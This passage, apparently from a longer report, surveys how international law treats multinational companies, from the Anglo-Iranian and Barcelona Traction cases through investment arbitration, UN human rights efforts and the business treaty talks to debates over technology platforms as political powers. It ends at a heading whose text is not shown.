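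The opinion did not mention companies, and lawyers have drawn different conclusions from it. Alvarez notes that if a subject is something that international law affects and that can bring at least some international claims, a corporation seems to qualify as much as an individual or an international organisation does. That is a fair reading of the definition, but the reasoning behind the definition is harder to apply to a company. States founded the UN by treaty and gave it public tasks, whereas a company's founders set it up under domestic law for their own purposes. Most of the international claims companies can now bring also rest on treaties concluded after 1949.

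Alvarez thinks the question of whether companies are subjects of international law is "at best a distraction". He warns people who want to hold companies to account under that law not to assume that this status would help them do so.

### Diplomatic protection and the Anglo-Iranian oil dispute, 1952

A company wronged abroad has traditionally depended on diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up a claim against another state for an injury to one of its nationals. The idea came from Vattel, who wrote that whoever mistreats a citizen indirectly offends that citizen's state. In practice, diplomatic protection most helped the nationals of strong states. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports to make it pay debts and compensation to their citizens and companies. The Hague conference of 1907 responded with a convention that barred states from using force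 to recover contract debts unless the debtor refused arbitration.

Britain used diplomatic protection twice for the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later renamed Anglo-Iranian and now BP. Iran, then called Persia, decided to cancel the company's oil concession in November 1932, and Britain took the matter to the Council of the League of Nations. The Council mediated, and the company and the Iranian government signed a new concession in April 1933. When Iran's parliament nationalised the oil industry in 1951, Britain took the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

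Iran had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1932, but the judges read its declaration as covering only disputes about treaties that Iran had accepted after ratifying the declaration. Britain therefore needed a later treaty. It argued that the 1933 concession was both a contract with the company and, because of the League's role, a treaty between the two governments.

The International Court of Justice disagreed. In *Anglo-Iranian Oil Co. Case* (1952), it held that the document was "nothing more than a concessionary contract between a government and a foreign corporation". Britain was not a party to it. The League had helped to settle a dispute arising from a private concession, but this did not turn the concession's terms into promises to Britain. The judges found by nine votes to five that they had no jurisdiction, so they never decided whether the nationalisation was lawful.

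The Court ruled that the contract was between Iran and the company only, so neither Iran nor Britain could use it to make claims against the other. It ruled this way even though the British government had held a majority of the company's shares since 1914.

Keeping companies and states apart in this way protected the weaker country. If the judges had accepted Britain's argument, a powerful company could have turned its contract into an international obligation with its home state's help. Iran would then have had to defend itself in a court whose jurisdiction it had not accepted for such disputes. But Iran's victory was only legal. The major oil companies boycotted its oil, and in August 1953 a coup backed by British and American intelligence overthrew Mohammad Mossadegh, the prime minister who had argued the case in person at The Hague.

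### Barcelona Traction and the ownership of a claim, 1970

Barcelona Traction was a Canadian holding company, set up in Toronto in 1911, whose subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity by the time of the Spanish Civil War. The war interrupted payments on its bonds, and afterwards the Spanish authorities refused it the foreign currency it needed to pay interest on its sterling bonds. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of these bonds asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt, and the court did so three days later. Court-appointed officials dismissed the managers, trustees issued new shares in the subsidiaries to replace those held abroad, and in 1952 a newly formed Spanish company bought the business at auction.

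Canada protested to Spain for several years and then stopped. Belgium took up the matter on the grounds that Belgians owned 88% of the shares. It put the net value of the business at about $88.6 million and claimed 88% of that. Spain denied that the shareholders were Belgian and argued that, in any case, Belgium had no right to claim for a Canadian company.

In *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim by fifteen votes to one. The court started from domestic law, because international law had no company law of its own. Domestic legal systems treat a company and its shareholders as separate persons. If someone wrongs the company, the shareholders may lose money, but the right to sue belongs to the company. Belgium had not alleged an attack on the shareholders' own rights, such as the right to vote at meetings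 or to receive a declared dividend.

Only the company's own state could therefore bring its claim. Under the traditional rule, this is the state under whose law the company is incorporated and where it has its registered office. For Barcelona Traction, that state was Canada. The judges acknowledged that some states also require other links, such as where the company is managed or who owns its shares, but found that no such test had won general acceptance. Canada could still have acted for the company but had stopped "of its own free will", and this did not transfer the right to Belgium.

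According to the International Court of Justice, a state that exercises diplomatic protection is asserting its own right. The state alone decides whether to act, how far to go and when to stop, and it may decide on political grounds unrelated to the case. A company that finds its government's efforts inadequate has no remedy in international law, although its home state's domestic law may give it one.

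The judges admitted that this might seem surprising after half a century of growth in foreign investment and multinational business. They said that the law had developed during an intense conflict of systems and interests, and that general rules could have emerged only with the consent of the states concerned. Investors who wanted more protection would need treaties or agreements with the host state. Some treaties already let companies bring claims themselves, but no such treaty applied between Belgium and Spain.

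### Two disputes, traced through the rules

Suppose a company incorporated and based in state A runs the software that schedules ships in every port of state B, and most of its shareholders live in state C.

The company switches the software off for a month, in breach of its contract. Ships queue offshore and B loses customs revenue. B can sue the company in B's courts, but the judgment will be worth little if the company has no property there. B can also sue in A's courts as an ordinary litigant, or go to commercial arbitration if the contract provides for it. It cannot take the company to the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties there. It also cannot hold A liable under the contract, because Iran's dispute with Britain established that a company's contract does not bind its home state. To bring an international claim against A, B would have to show that A had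 broken a duty of its own, either because the company's conduct counted as A's or because A had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm.

Now suppose B seizes the company's data centre without compensation. The company must normally try B's courts first. If they provide no remedy, it can ask A for diplomatic protection, but A may refuse, or may drop the claim in return for something it wants more, such as fishing rights or a military base. If A goes ahead, it claims that B has broken an obligation owed to A. The two states can negotiate, but the International Court of Justice can hear the dispute only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. C can do nothing about its shareholders' losses. The company can take B to arbitration itself only if an investment treaty or its agreement with B allows it.

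Without such an agreement, the first dispute becomes international only if A is at fault, and the second only if A chooses to pursue it. The company's size does not change either rule, but it does affect how A behaves, because a government is more likely to press a company's claim, and less likely to restrain the company, when its economy or armed forces depend on that company. If A is also a strong state, it can put pressure on B without going to court. B would then face the company's power through A's foreign policy, and B's equality with A would protect it only to the extent that A obeyed the law.

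## Attempts to give multinational companies international duties, 1972–2026

In March 1972 the American columnist Jack Anderson published internal papers of the International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation (ITT), a US conglomerate that owned 70% of Chile's telephone company. The papers showed that in 1970 ITT had tried to stop Salvador Allende, a socialist who planned to nationalise major industries, from becoming president, and had offered the CIA up to $1 million to that end. A US Senate committee later found that ITT had also passed about $350,000 to one of Allende's opponents, and that the CIA had advised it on how to do so discreetly.

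The rule against intervening in another country's affairs binds states, so Chile could invoke it against the United States but not against ITT. Since 1972, governments, UN experts and judges have tried several times to give companies international duties of their own. These attempts have mostly produced duties for states and recommendations for companies.

### The UN code of conduct, 1972–1992

Chile raised the affair at the UN. In July 1972 the Economic and Social Council called for a study of how multinational companies affect development and international relations. In December Allende told the General Assembly that such companies interfered in the basic decisions of states while answering to no parliament. In 1974 the Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, a non-binding resolution under which transnational corporations "shall not intervene in the internal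 affairs of a host State". The UN also set up a commission to negotiate a full code of conduct.

Negotiations on the code began in 1977. The draft would have required companies to respect the sovereignty of host countries, obey their laws, disclose information about their business and stay out of internal politics. Later UN texts have mostly concerned harm to individuals and communities, but the code also covered harm to a country's ability to govern itself, the kind ITT had attempted.

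The governments could not agree on whether the code should be binding or what host states should owe companies in return. The United States and other home states wanted the code to include rules for host states too, including fair treatment and full compensation for nationalised property under international law. Latin American governments refused, because they had long held that foreign investors deserved no better treatment than local people and should use local courts. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted the code to exclude their state enterprises.

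By the late 1980s fewer governments wanted a code. The debt crisis that began in 1982 had cut many developing countries off from bank lending, and they were now competing for investment from the companies they had hoped to restrain. In 1992 the negotiators gave up, and the UN closed its centre on transnational corporations and moved the work to its trade and development body, UNCTAD.

### How companies gained the right to sue states

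Home states had wanted the code to protect investors, and they got that protection through treaties between pairs of states instead. UNCTAD counted 385 bilateral investment treaties at the end of 1989 and 1,857 ten years later. In these treaties, each state promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. Most also contain a standing offer to arbitrate, which a company accepts by filing a claim, usually without having to go to the host state's courts first. Each side typically picks one arbitrator, and a third presides.

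This reversed the rule in *Barcelona Traction*, under which the claim belonged to the wronged company's home state, so a company no longer depends on its government to bring an international claim. According to an article in Just Security, an American online law forum, a company that files under the World Bank's arbitration convention stops its home state from pursuing the same dispute through diplomatic protection. States that have joined that convention or the New York Convention must enforce the resulting award, which can be challenged only on narrow grounds.

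Arato (2015) argues in *Corporations as Lawmakers* that companies can now also write some of the international law they enforce. He bases this on three changes in how arbitrators read investment treaties. Arbitrators now treat a contract between a company and a state as protected by the treaty, protect it about as strongly as property, and let a company change its nationality to gain access to a better treaty. A contract under a country's own law can therefore become an international obligation, and the state cannot excuse a breach by citing a law it passed later.

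His examples come mainly from public services. Azurix, an American company, had a 30-year contract to supply water in the province of Buenos Aires. The contract ended after disputes over water quality and an outbreak of algae, and in 2006 a tribunal ordered Argentina to pay over $165 million. In *CMS Gas v. Argentina* (2005), arbitrators awarded CMS $133 million for losses from government measures during Argentina's financial crisis of 2001–2002, even though the investment had kept part of its value. Argentina refused to pay either award for years, then settled in 2013 at a discount of about 25%, after the World Bank made payment a condition for considering a large loan.

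In a third case, the American company Bechtel moved its interest in a Bolivian water concession to a Dutch holding company, which gave it access to a treaty between Bolivia and the Netherlands. The case is weaker evidence of corporate power than it first appears, because the tribunal accepted jurisdiction but never ruled on the merits, and the investors dropped the claim in 2006 for a token payment of two bolivianos (about 30 US cents).

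The word "lawmaker" is also a little too strong, because a company can create an international obligation only for a state that has signed both a contract with it and a suitable treaty. But Arato is right that many governments did not foresee what they were agreeing to, since much of the law came from arbitrators interpreting vague treaty terms. These obligations considerably affect two of the four protections, because the state's consent is weaker and the state may have to pay for using its authority over its own territory. A foreign-owned data centre could well qualify as a protected investment.

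Host states gained little in return. Few investment treaties let a state, or people harmed by an investor, start arbitration against the company.

### Urbaser v. Argentina, 2016

A state can sometimes bring a counterclaim against a company that has taken it to arbitration. Urbaser, a Spanish company, held shares in a firm with a 30-year concession to supply water and sewerage to part of Greater Buenos Aires. The business failed after Argentina ended the peso's link to the dollar in 2002, and the province cancelled the concession in 2006 because the firm had not built the connections it had promised. When Urbaser and another shareholder claimed compensation, Argentina counterclaimed that their failure to invest had violated local people's human right to water.

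Urbaser argued that human rights law binds only states. The tribunal disagreed in its December 2016 award, reasoning that investors who hold rights under international law cannot be immune in principle from duties under it. It also cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the 1966 covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, both of which deny any state, group or person the right to destroy the rights they list.

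The arbitrators then said that a company could have a direct international duty not to destroy people's access to water, but that the duty to provide water belonged to Argentina. The company shared that duty only to the extent that the concession contract required. Argentina lost its counterclaim because it was complaining about a failure to provide water. The tribunal also found that Argentina had treated the shareholders unfairly, but awarded them no damages.

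The same distinction would matter for a company that runs a hospital's computer systems. On the tribunal's reasoning, deliberately disabling the systems might breach an international duty, while declining to renew the contract probably would not. Even the first conclusion is uncertain, because later tribunals do not have to follow the award. States that have recovered money from investors have relied on more settled law. In *Burlington Resources v. Ecuador* (2017), Ecuador won about $42 million from an American oil company, mostly for pollution, under Ecuadorian law. Ecuador could bring that counterclaim only because the company had sued first.

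A few governments have tried to write companies' duties into investment treaties. Just Security cites the treaty that Morocco and Nigeria signed in December 2016, which requires investors to uphold human rights in the host state and bars them from running their investments in ways that circumvent that state's human rights, environmental and labour obligations.

### From the UN Norms to the Guiding Principles, 2003–2011

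In August 2003, while investment law was developing case by case, a group of UN human rights experts approved the Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations, an attempt to set out companies' duties in a single document. The Norms would have required companies to promote and protect a long list of human rights within their "spheres of activity and influence". Alvarez calls them a "wish fulfillment fantasy" because the experts took many of the duties from treaties that bind only states, or from texts that bind nobody. The United States and several other governments attacked the Norms, and in 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members were states, declared that they had no legal standing.

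John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist whom the UN appointed in 2005 to work on the subject, soon abandoned the Norms too. One of his objections was that if duties grow with influence, the company with the most influence over a weak state takes on the most public tasks there. He pointed out that companies are not democratic institutions, and he feared that treating them as equal partners in protecting human rights would make governments less responsible to their own citizens.

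The Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed his alternative, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, in June 2011. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, which they already have under their treaties. Companies of any size have a responsibility to respect human rights, which Ruggie derived from society's expectations rather than from law. This responsibility includes checking for human rights risks, dealing with them and reporting on what they have done. Both states and companies should provide remedies for victims.

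The Principles gave companies a "responsibility" rather than a "duty", and so created no new legal obligations. This made it possible for governments to endorse them, and many large companies adopted them for the same reason. According to the official commentary, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, but does not prohibit it either.

Some governments have since made part of the responsibility compulsory. France passed a law in 2017 that requires its largest companies to prevent serious abuses in their operations and supply chains. The European Union adopted a broader directive in 2024, but in December 2025 its legislators agreed to limit it to much larger companies.

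### Suing companies in national courts

Victims' lawyers wanted courts to apply international law directly to companies. They turned to the Alien Tort Statute, a US law of 1789 that lets foreigners sue in federal courts over wrongs that violate "the law of nations". Alvarez describes these suits as the human rights advocate's answer to sovereign immunity, because a victim who could not sue a government could sue the businesses that supported it.

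The approach looked promising at first. In 2003 a New York judge held that people from Sudan could sue Talisman, a Canadian oil company, for complicity in genocide and other atrocities. Two leading international lawyers, James Crawford and Christopher Greenwood, had given evidence that international law did not make companies liable, but the judge reasoned that if an act is illegal for one person, it should also be illegal for a group of people organised for profit. The plaintiffs eventually lost because they could not prove their allegations.

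The US Supreme Court then closed most of this route in two decisions. In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), Nigerians accused Shell companies of helping Nigeria's military to kill and torture protesters in the Niger Delta. A lower court had dismissed the case, holding that customary international law did not recognise corporate liability. The Supreme Court left that question open and ruled that the statute did not cover events abroad unless they had a strong enough connection with the United States. A company's mere presence in the country was not enough.

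In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), about 6,000 victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories accused a Jordanian bank of channelling money to the groups responsible, partly through its New York branch. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that nobody could sue a foreign company under the Alien Tort Statute. The majority worried about friction with other countries, and Jordan, a small state, had called the case a "grave affront" to its sovereignty, in effect using its sovereign equality to shield a company.

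In *Nevsun Resources v. Araya* (2020), Canada's Supreme Court voted five to four to let Eritrean workers' claims under customary international law go to trial. The workers said they had done forced labour, as military conscripts, at a mine in which the Canadian company Nevsun had a majority stake. The majority held that it was not "plain and obvious" that international law exempts companies from direct liability for violating its most fundamental rules. Nevsun settled later that year, so no court decided whether the company had broken any of those rules.

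Claimants in Britain have done better with ordinary negligence law. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let about 1,800 Zambian villagers sue a British parent company over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. The villagers only had to show that the parent company might have owed them a duty of care, not that companies are subjects of international law.

### The treaty negotiations, 2014–2026

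Many developing countries were dissatisfied with the Guiding Principles. In June 2014 the Human Rights Council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to accept a proposal by Ecuador and South Africa to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States and every EU country then on the Council voted against it. According to the chronology in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty*, the treaty's working group has met every year since 2018 to discuss successive drafts, the latest complete one from July 2023.

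The list of elements that the group's Ecuadorian chair proposed in 2017 included direct duties for companies, but the first full draft, a year later, did not. Since then the drafts have put the duties on states, which would have to make companies liable under domestic law. The chair's suggested redraft of Articles 4 to 11, from October 2025, also puts the duties on states. They would have to investigate abuses, require companies to check for human rights risks and create legal liability for those that cause harm. The redraft also covers holding parent companies to account for abuses in their value chains, and judges who decline a case because another country's courts would be more convenient, even where that would leave the victims without any court.

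The redraft has no legal status, and progress on it has been slow. According to *Linda Wood Reporting From the Eleventh session* (2025), which Wood's host published with the text of the redraft, delegations made only general comments in October 2025 and asked for more time. The introduction to her account criticises the whole approach for relying on states to discipline companies, when states are much harder to compel than companies.

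The twelfth session took place in Geneva from 12 to 16 October 2026. Negotiators had a summary of the year's consultations and more suggested redrafting to consider. Friends of the Earth International, in *UN Binding Treaty negotiations kick off as Checkmate on corporate power nears*, was optimistic about "a strong Binding Treaty on the horizon". CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development organisations, was more cautious and asked for substance over speed in the next draft. It said negotiators had still not dealt properly with access to justice and accountability across whole value chains, among other points.

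The treaty would do little unless the home states of large companies joined it. In October 2023 the EU still had no mandate to negotiate, as France's human rights commission (CNCDH) complained in its *Opinion on the Updated Draft Business and Human Rights Treaty* (2023). In 2026 CIDSE was still calling the engagement of the EU and its members crucial. The United States, where most leading AI companies are based, opposed the project from the start.

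The treaty also has a narrower subject than the abandoned code. It concerns human rights abuses, and a company could put severe pressure on a government without committing any. Sovereign equality has a different role in these talks. The UN Human Rights Council's *Updated draft legally binding instrument* (2024) records a proposal by Egypt, Cuba, Bolivia and Iran for a preamble that upholds "the principles of sovereign equality" and territorial integrity. Similar clauses in other treaties, such as the UN Convention against Corruption, stop states from exercising jurisdiction on one another's territory. In this treaty, the wording could protect a host state from foreign courts that judge events inside its borders. It could also give a government that works closely with an abusive company a reason to object when those courts try to help the victims.

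### Making the home state answer

Since companies have so few international duties, a harmed state has to look for a breach by the home state. One way is attribution, the legal test for when a private actor's conduct counts as the conduct of a state. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001), which courts widely treat as customary law. Three of them matter most for companies:

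- Under Article 5, a state answers for a company that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private prison operator, when the company acts in that capacity.
- Under Article 8, it answers for a company that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- Under Article 11, it answers for conduct that it afterwards acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The Dutch East India Company would easily have met the test in Article 5. Few modern companies would, so the usual question is whether a state controlled the company's conduct, and the standard for control is high. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels. The court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because it saw no proof that the United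 States controlled the specific operations. State ownership of a company is not enough either. A government is responsible for a company cutting off a foreign customer if it ordered the cut-off, but generally not if it only buys from the company, subsidises it or privately welcomes its decision.

Besides attributing the conduct to the home state, a claimant must show that it broke a rule binding that state. In the same judgment, the Court held that the United States had not violated the customary rule against intervention when it stopped economic aid to Nicaragua and imposed a trade embargo. States are largely free to stop trading with one another unless they have promised otherwise. A state that depends on foreign cloud services might therefore prove that a foreign government ordered them cut off, but still fail to show that the order was unlawful.

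Due diligence avoids the problem of control. It requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop those under its control from seriously harming other states, so the state answers for its own failure to act. In the classic case, fumes from a private company's smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held Canada responsible and set limits on the smelter's operation.

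In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the same idea to greenhouse gases. Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 300,000 people, had led a campaign for the General Assembly to ask the Court what international law requires of states on climate change. The judges answered unanimously, in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, that a state can break the law by failing to take the legislative and regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by companies under its jurisdiction. The wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate, so the Court did not have to attribute the companies' emissions to the state.

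How far a home state's duty of due diligence helps against an AI company depends on the harm. If a company's system damaged a foreign power grid after its home government had ignored clear warnings, the comparison with the Trail Smelter case would be fairly close. The duty is harder to apply when a company withdraws a service, because the other state usually had no right to the service under international law. States also disagree on whether due diligence is a general obligation in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of UN experts from 20 governments listed it only as a voluntary norm, and the United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a binding rule.

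A dependent state would then need a court with jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, during the Nicaragua case, and China's present government has never given one. Vanuatu avoided this obstacle by requesting an advisory opinion, which does not require any state to accept jurisdiction. But advisory opinions are not binding, and the request needed a majority in the General Assembly.

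### Whether companies should be subjects of international law

Some lawyers think these difficulties come from an outdated idea of who the subjects of international law are. According to Alvarez, the British lawyer Andrew Clapham argued in 2006 that if a newspaper such as The Sunday Times can hold rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, it can presumably also bear duties under human rights law. The article in Just Security makes the case more fully. It takes from the *Reparation for Injuries* opinion four conditions for international personality. An entity must exist independently, be able to hold international rights or obligations, actually hold some, and be able to enforce rights. The article argues that investment law shows companies meet all four.

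The usual reply is that states granted these rights one treaty at a time and can take them back. Bolivia, for example, left the World Bank's arbitration convention in 2007. A specific right to sue does not imply a general set of duties. Greenwood argued in the Talisman case that human rights law gives rights to individuals but obligations only to states. Alvarez adds that it is circular to infer that companies are legal persons from the fact that the law sometimes treats them as such.

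*In Defence of Direct Obligations for Businesses Under International Human Rights Law* (López Latorre, 2020) answers part of this objection by separating whether a duty exists from whether it is enforced. López Latorre thinks companies already have direct obligations, because everyone must respect human dignity, but concedes that these obligations depend wholly on states to implement and enforce them. His argument may help a judge who is willing to apply international standards to a company, but it is much less useful to a state whose own courts cannot reach the company.

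Alsudais (2026), in *Beyond the State-Centric Binary*, would go further and recognise multinationals as "secondary limited subjects". The law would presume that they have certain responsibilities, in line with their actual impact, and companies could rebut the presumption. He believes that many lawyers resist this because they confuse legal personality with statehood. The proposal would suit companies with state-scale power better than a uniform rule. But it comes close to the idea that duties grow with influence, which Ruggie rejected in the Norms, and states would have to agree on who measures the impact.

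Alvarez would drop the word "subject". He follows Rosalyn Higgins, a former president of the International Court of Justice, who wrote that lawyers had built "an intellectual prison of our own choosing" by dividing the world into subjects and objects. She preferred to call states, companies and individuals participants. The term suits companies because they advise government delegations, help set technical standards and shape investment law through the cases they bring.

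Treating companies as participants can also be too comfortable for them, because a participant has a part in making the rules but no particular duty to obey them. Campaigners at the treaty talks already object to companies having a part in making the rules. In a Friends of the Earth International press release, Carmen Blanco complains that corporate lobbyists attend as "non-governmental organisations" and demand respect for corporate rights. Alvarez could answer that he does not oppose duties, but would look for them in particular treaties rather than deduce them from a label.

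A third group fears what companies would gain. In 1983 the American lawyer Jonathan Charney supported letting companies take part in making international law but thought it unwise to give them full legal personality. Alvarez cites *Citizens United* (2010) as a warning. In that case the US Supreme Court treated companies as associations of people and struck down limits on their election spending. Judges and arbitrators who hear that companies are international persons may take this literally and grant them more rights against the governments that hoped to restrain them.

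Companies obtained international rights without accepting the duties, even though states withheld the status of subjects of international law from them. Arato concludes that international law has gone too far in empowering multinationals against states while remaining too hesitant to hold them accountable, and the record since 1992 supports his conclusion. There is still good reason to define any new duty narrowly, so that it does not also give companies a claim to public authority.

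States can give companies specific international duties without settling the companies' general status in international law, as Kelsen thought possible. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) forbids any "natural or juridical person", which includes a company, to appropriate part of the deep seabed. A 1969 convention makes a tanker's owner liable for oil spills. Legal theory has therefore been a smaller obstacle than politics. The code failed because governments disagreed about it, the Norms failed because governments rejected them, and the proposed treaty has stalled partly because the home states of large companies do not want it.

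### The Global Digital Compact, 2024

The main UN text on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact, shows the same reluctance. Chesterman writes that when governments negotiated it for a summit in September 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious institutions. In paragraph 23(a), states commit to bring their technology laws into line with international law by 2030. In paragraph 25(a), they only call on companies to respect human rights and to assess the risks to those rights throughout the life of a technology.

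Neither paragraph is legally binding. Treaties and customary law already bind states to most of the obligations behind paragraph 23(a), however, so a government that ignores it may still be breaking the law. For companies, paragraph 25(a) rests on the Guiding Principles, which are also voluntary. The companies did not sign the Compact, and it creates no body to rule on whether they comply. Both paragraphs concern people's rights, so contracts and domestic law are left to govern how a company should treat a government that relies on its services.

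## Technology platforms as political powers, 2017–2024

While UN negotiators argued over whether companies could have international duties, some governments began to deal with large technology companies much as they dealt with foreign powers. Writers disagreed over whether these companies had become powers in their own right or whether states could still overrule them. The debate was mostly about the companies behind social networks, search engines, phones and cloud services, and less about frontier AI. Disputes in China, Brazil and Ukraine between 2020 and 2024 gave both sides evidence.

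### Denmark's ambassador to the technology industry

In January 2017 the Danish foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, announced that he would appoint an ambassador to deal with companies such as Google, Apple and Microsoft. "These companies have become a new kind of nation", he said, as quoted in The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark to appoint world's first digital ambassador*. He chose Casper Klynge, a career diplomat and then ambassador to Indonesia. Klynge started work in Silicon Valley that September.

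Klynge told Reuters that many of these companies had more influence than most nations. The resulting article, Fortune's *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage* (2017), compared Denmark's gross domestic product of $310 billion with Facebook's market value of $437 billion, which has the same flaw as comparing Nvidia with Germany. Klynge made a better argument from daily life in an interview for VentureBeat's *Tech giants, small countries, and the future of techplomacy* (2019), saying that Google or Facebook affected him more than many countries did. He also thought they differed from older multinationals because a single company could run a search engine, develop self-driving cars and collect data on people at many levels.

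The appointment did not change the companies' legal position. Diplomatic relations exist only between states, and Klynge told the journalist Tim Johnson (*As US high tech surges, Silicon Valley becomes a diplomatic outpost*, 2017) that he would not present credentials or a letter from the Danish queen to the head of Facebook. His work resembled lobbying in reverse, because he represented a government and sought meetings with companies that were free to refuse.

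Klynge told VentureBeat that Denmark could do little alone: "We'll never win the fight with the big tech companies." He said it needed the support of other countries, starting with its partners in the European Union. In 2020 he left to run Microsoft's relations with European governments. Denmark kept the post, and other countries created similar ones. According to the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, more than 30 countries now attend an annual retreat for cyber and technology diplomats.

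### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

Less than three weeks after Samuelsen's announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention", a treaty to protect civilians from government hacking in peacetime. The name refers to the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in wartime. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) proposed that governments promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, and not to steal intellectual property by hacking. If governments discovered a flaw in a company's software, they would report it to the company instead of keeping it for their own use. An independent body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible.

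The UN code and the Norms had tried to give companies duties, whereas Smith, a company executive, proposed new duties for states. He justified this by pointing out that private companies own and run most of cyberspace, including the undersea cables and data centres, and are usually the first to respond when a government attacks it. Microsoft had already taken 60 internet domains, in 49 countries, away from hackers working for states, but even this, its most police-like activity, depended on orders from a US federal court.

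Smith also called on the industry to act as a "neutral Digital Switzerland" that would protect customers everywhere and not help any government attack them. He took his proposal for a treaty to the UN in Geneva in November 2017, but governments never negotiated one. Companies could make their own commitments without a treaty, and in April 2018, 34 of them signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, publicly promising to defend all their users and not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent people and businesses.

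### Companies as "Digital Switzerlands"

In *Digital Switzerlands* (2019), the American law professor Eichensehr tested Smith's phrase as a serious claim. She found two ideas in it. Parity means that the companies are equal to governments, and neutrality means that they favour no government, including their own, over another.

Scale was part of the evidence for parity. Facebook had 1.47 billion daily users in 2018, more than the population of China, though Eichensehr points out that a company's power over its users is much more limited than a state's power over its people. In a combined ranking of countries and companies by annual revenue, a fairer comparison than market value, Apple came 25th, several places above Switzerland. But Walmart and Shell ranked higher than Apple, so wealth alone does not explain why people compared technology companies in particular to states.

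She gives more weight to what the companies did. In 2014 a group of them, including Microsoft and Cisco, removed more than 43,000 installations of spying tools that they linked to Chinese intelligence. They planned and carried out the operation without any government's involvement.

Technology companies do not meet the legal tests of statehood, since they have no territory and no government recognises them as states. Eichensehr thinks they come closest to sovereignty from the perspective of individual users, who are subject to a company's rules as well as their state's.

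The companies had a commercial reason to claim neutrality. In 2017 Alphabet earned 53% of its revenue outside the United States, and Apple 63%. Foreign customers had also become suspicious after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American surveillance. In 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, Apple replied that other governments would then demand the same tool. Under the resulting policy, as Eichensehr describes it, the company refuses the US government anything it would refuse every other government.

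A neutral company still has to obey local law or leave the country, a choice that Switzerland does not face. In 2017 Apple removed apps that let users get around censorship from its Chinese store. Eichensehr explains such decisions with a triangle of governments, companies and users. A company usually resists a government when it believes it is defending its users, and usually complies when users and government seem to agree, as when a democracy enforces its own laws. The weakness is that companies decide for themselves what their users want. Apple, for example, argued that Chinese users were better off with a censored store than with none.

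Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a harder test of neutrality. Microsoft helped defend Ukrainian networks, in keeping with its promise to protect any customer under attack, but its decision a week later to suspend new sales in Russia was inconsistent with that promise. By November, it had committed more than $400 million in support to Ukraine.

### Bremmer's "technopolar" thesis

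Ian Bremmer, an American political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, went further than Eichensehr. He argued in "The Technopolar Moment" (Foreign Affairs, October 2021) that the largest technology companies had become geopolitical actors in their own right. A world is called unipolar, bipolar or multipolar when it has one, two or several leading states. Bremmer used "technopolar" for a world in which technology companies are also among the leading powers.

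Bremmer's central claim is that these companies have sovereignty over digital space. In *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order*, Bremmer (2021) explains that they build that space, write its rules and algorithms, own the data and decide who may enter. He never thought of oil companies or banks in this way, because they operate in physical space, within a government's territory and under its regulation. In a written summary, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he extends the contrast to the East India Company, which he says also worked through governments, but this describes the company poorly because it ruled Bengal itself.

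Bremmer's main example is the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used. No public authority had ordered any of this. Bremmer contrasts the companies' response with that of Congress and the courts, which he says failed to act. He overstates the contrast, because the House of Representatives impeached Trump a week after the attack and federal prosecutors eventually charged more than 1,500 people. Still, no law required Facebook and Twitter to consult anyone before they suspended a sitting president.

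Bremmer also sorts the companies by their attitude to states:

- "Globalists", such as Apple, want governments to leave them alone so that they can sell everywhere.
- "National champions", such as Huawei and to some extent Microsoft, align themselves with a home government.
- "Techno-utopians", such as Elon Musk in some of his ventures, expect technology to make governments much less important.

Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) argues that technology companies have two advantages over states, their dominance of digital space and their supply of a growing share of the infrastructure that economies and governments run on. Only control of infrastructure clearly supports the claim that companies can subject states to their will, because a government can function without a social network but not without its communications or stored data. That control has little to do with the idea of a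 separate digital realm.

Bremmer concedes in his summary that the servers, money and staff behind cyberspace are in places that states control. He adds that governments differ in their ability to use that control, a qualification that matters greatly for weaker states.

### The replies of Walt and Drezner

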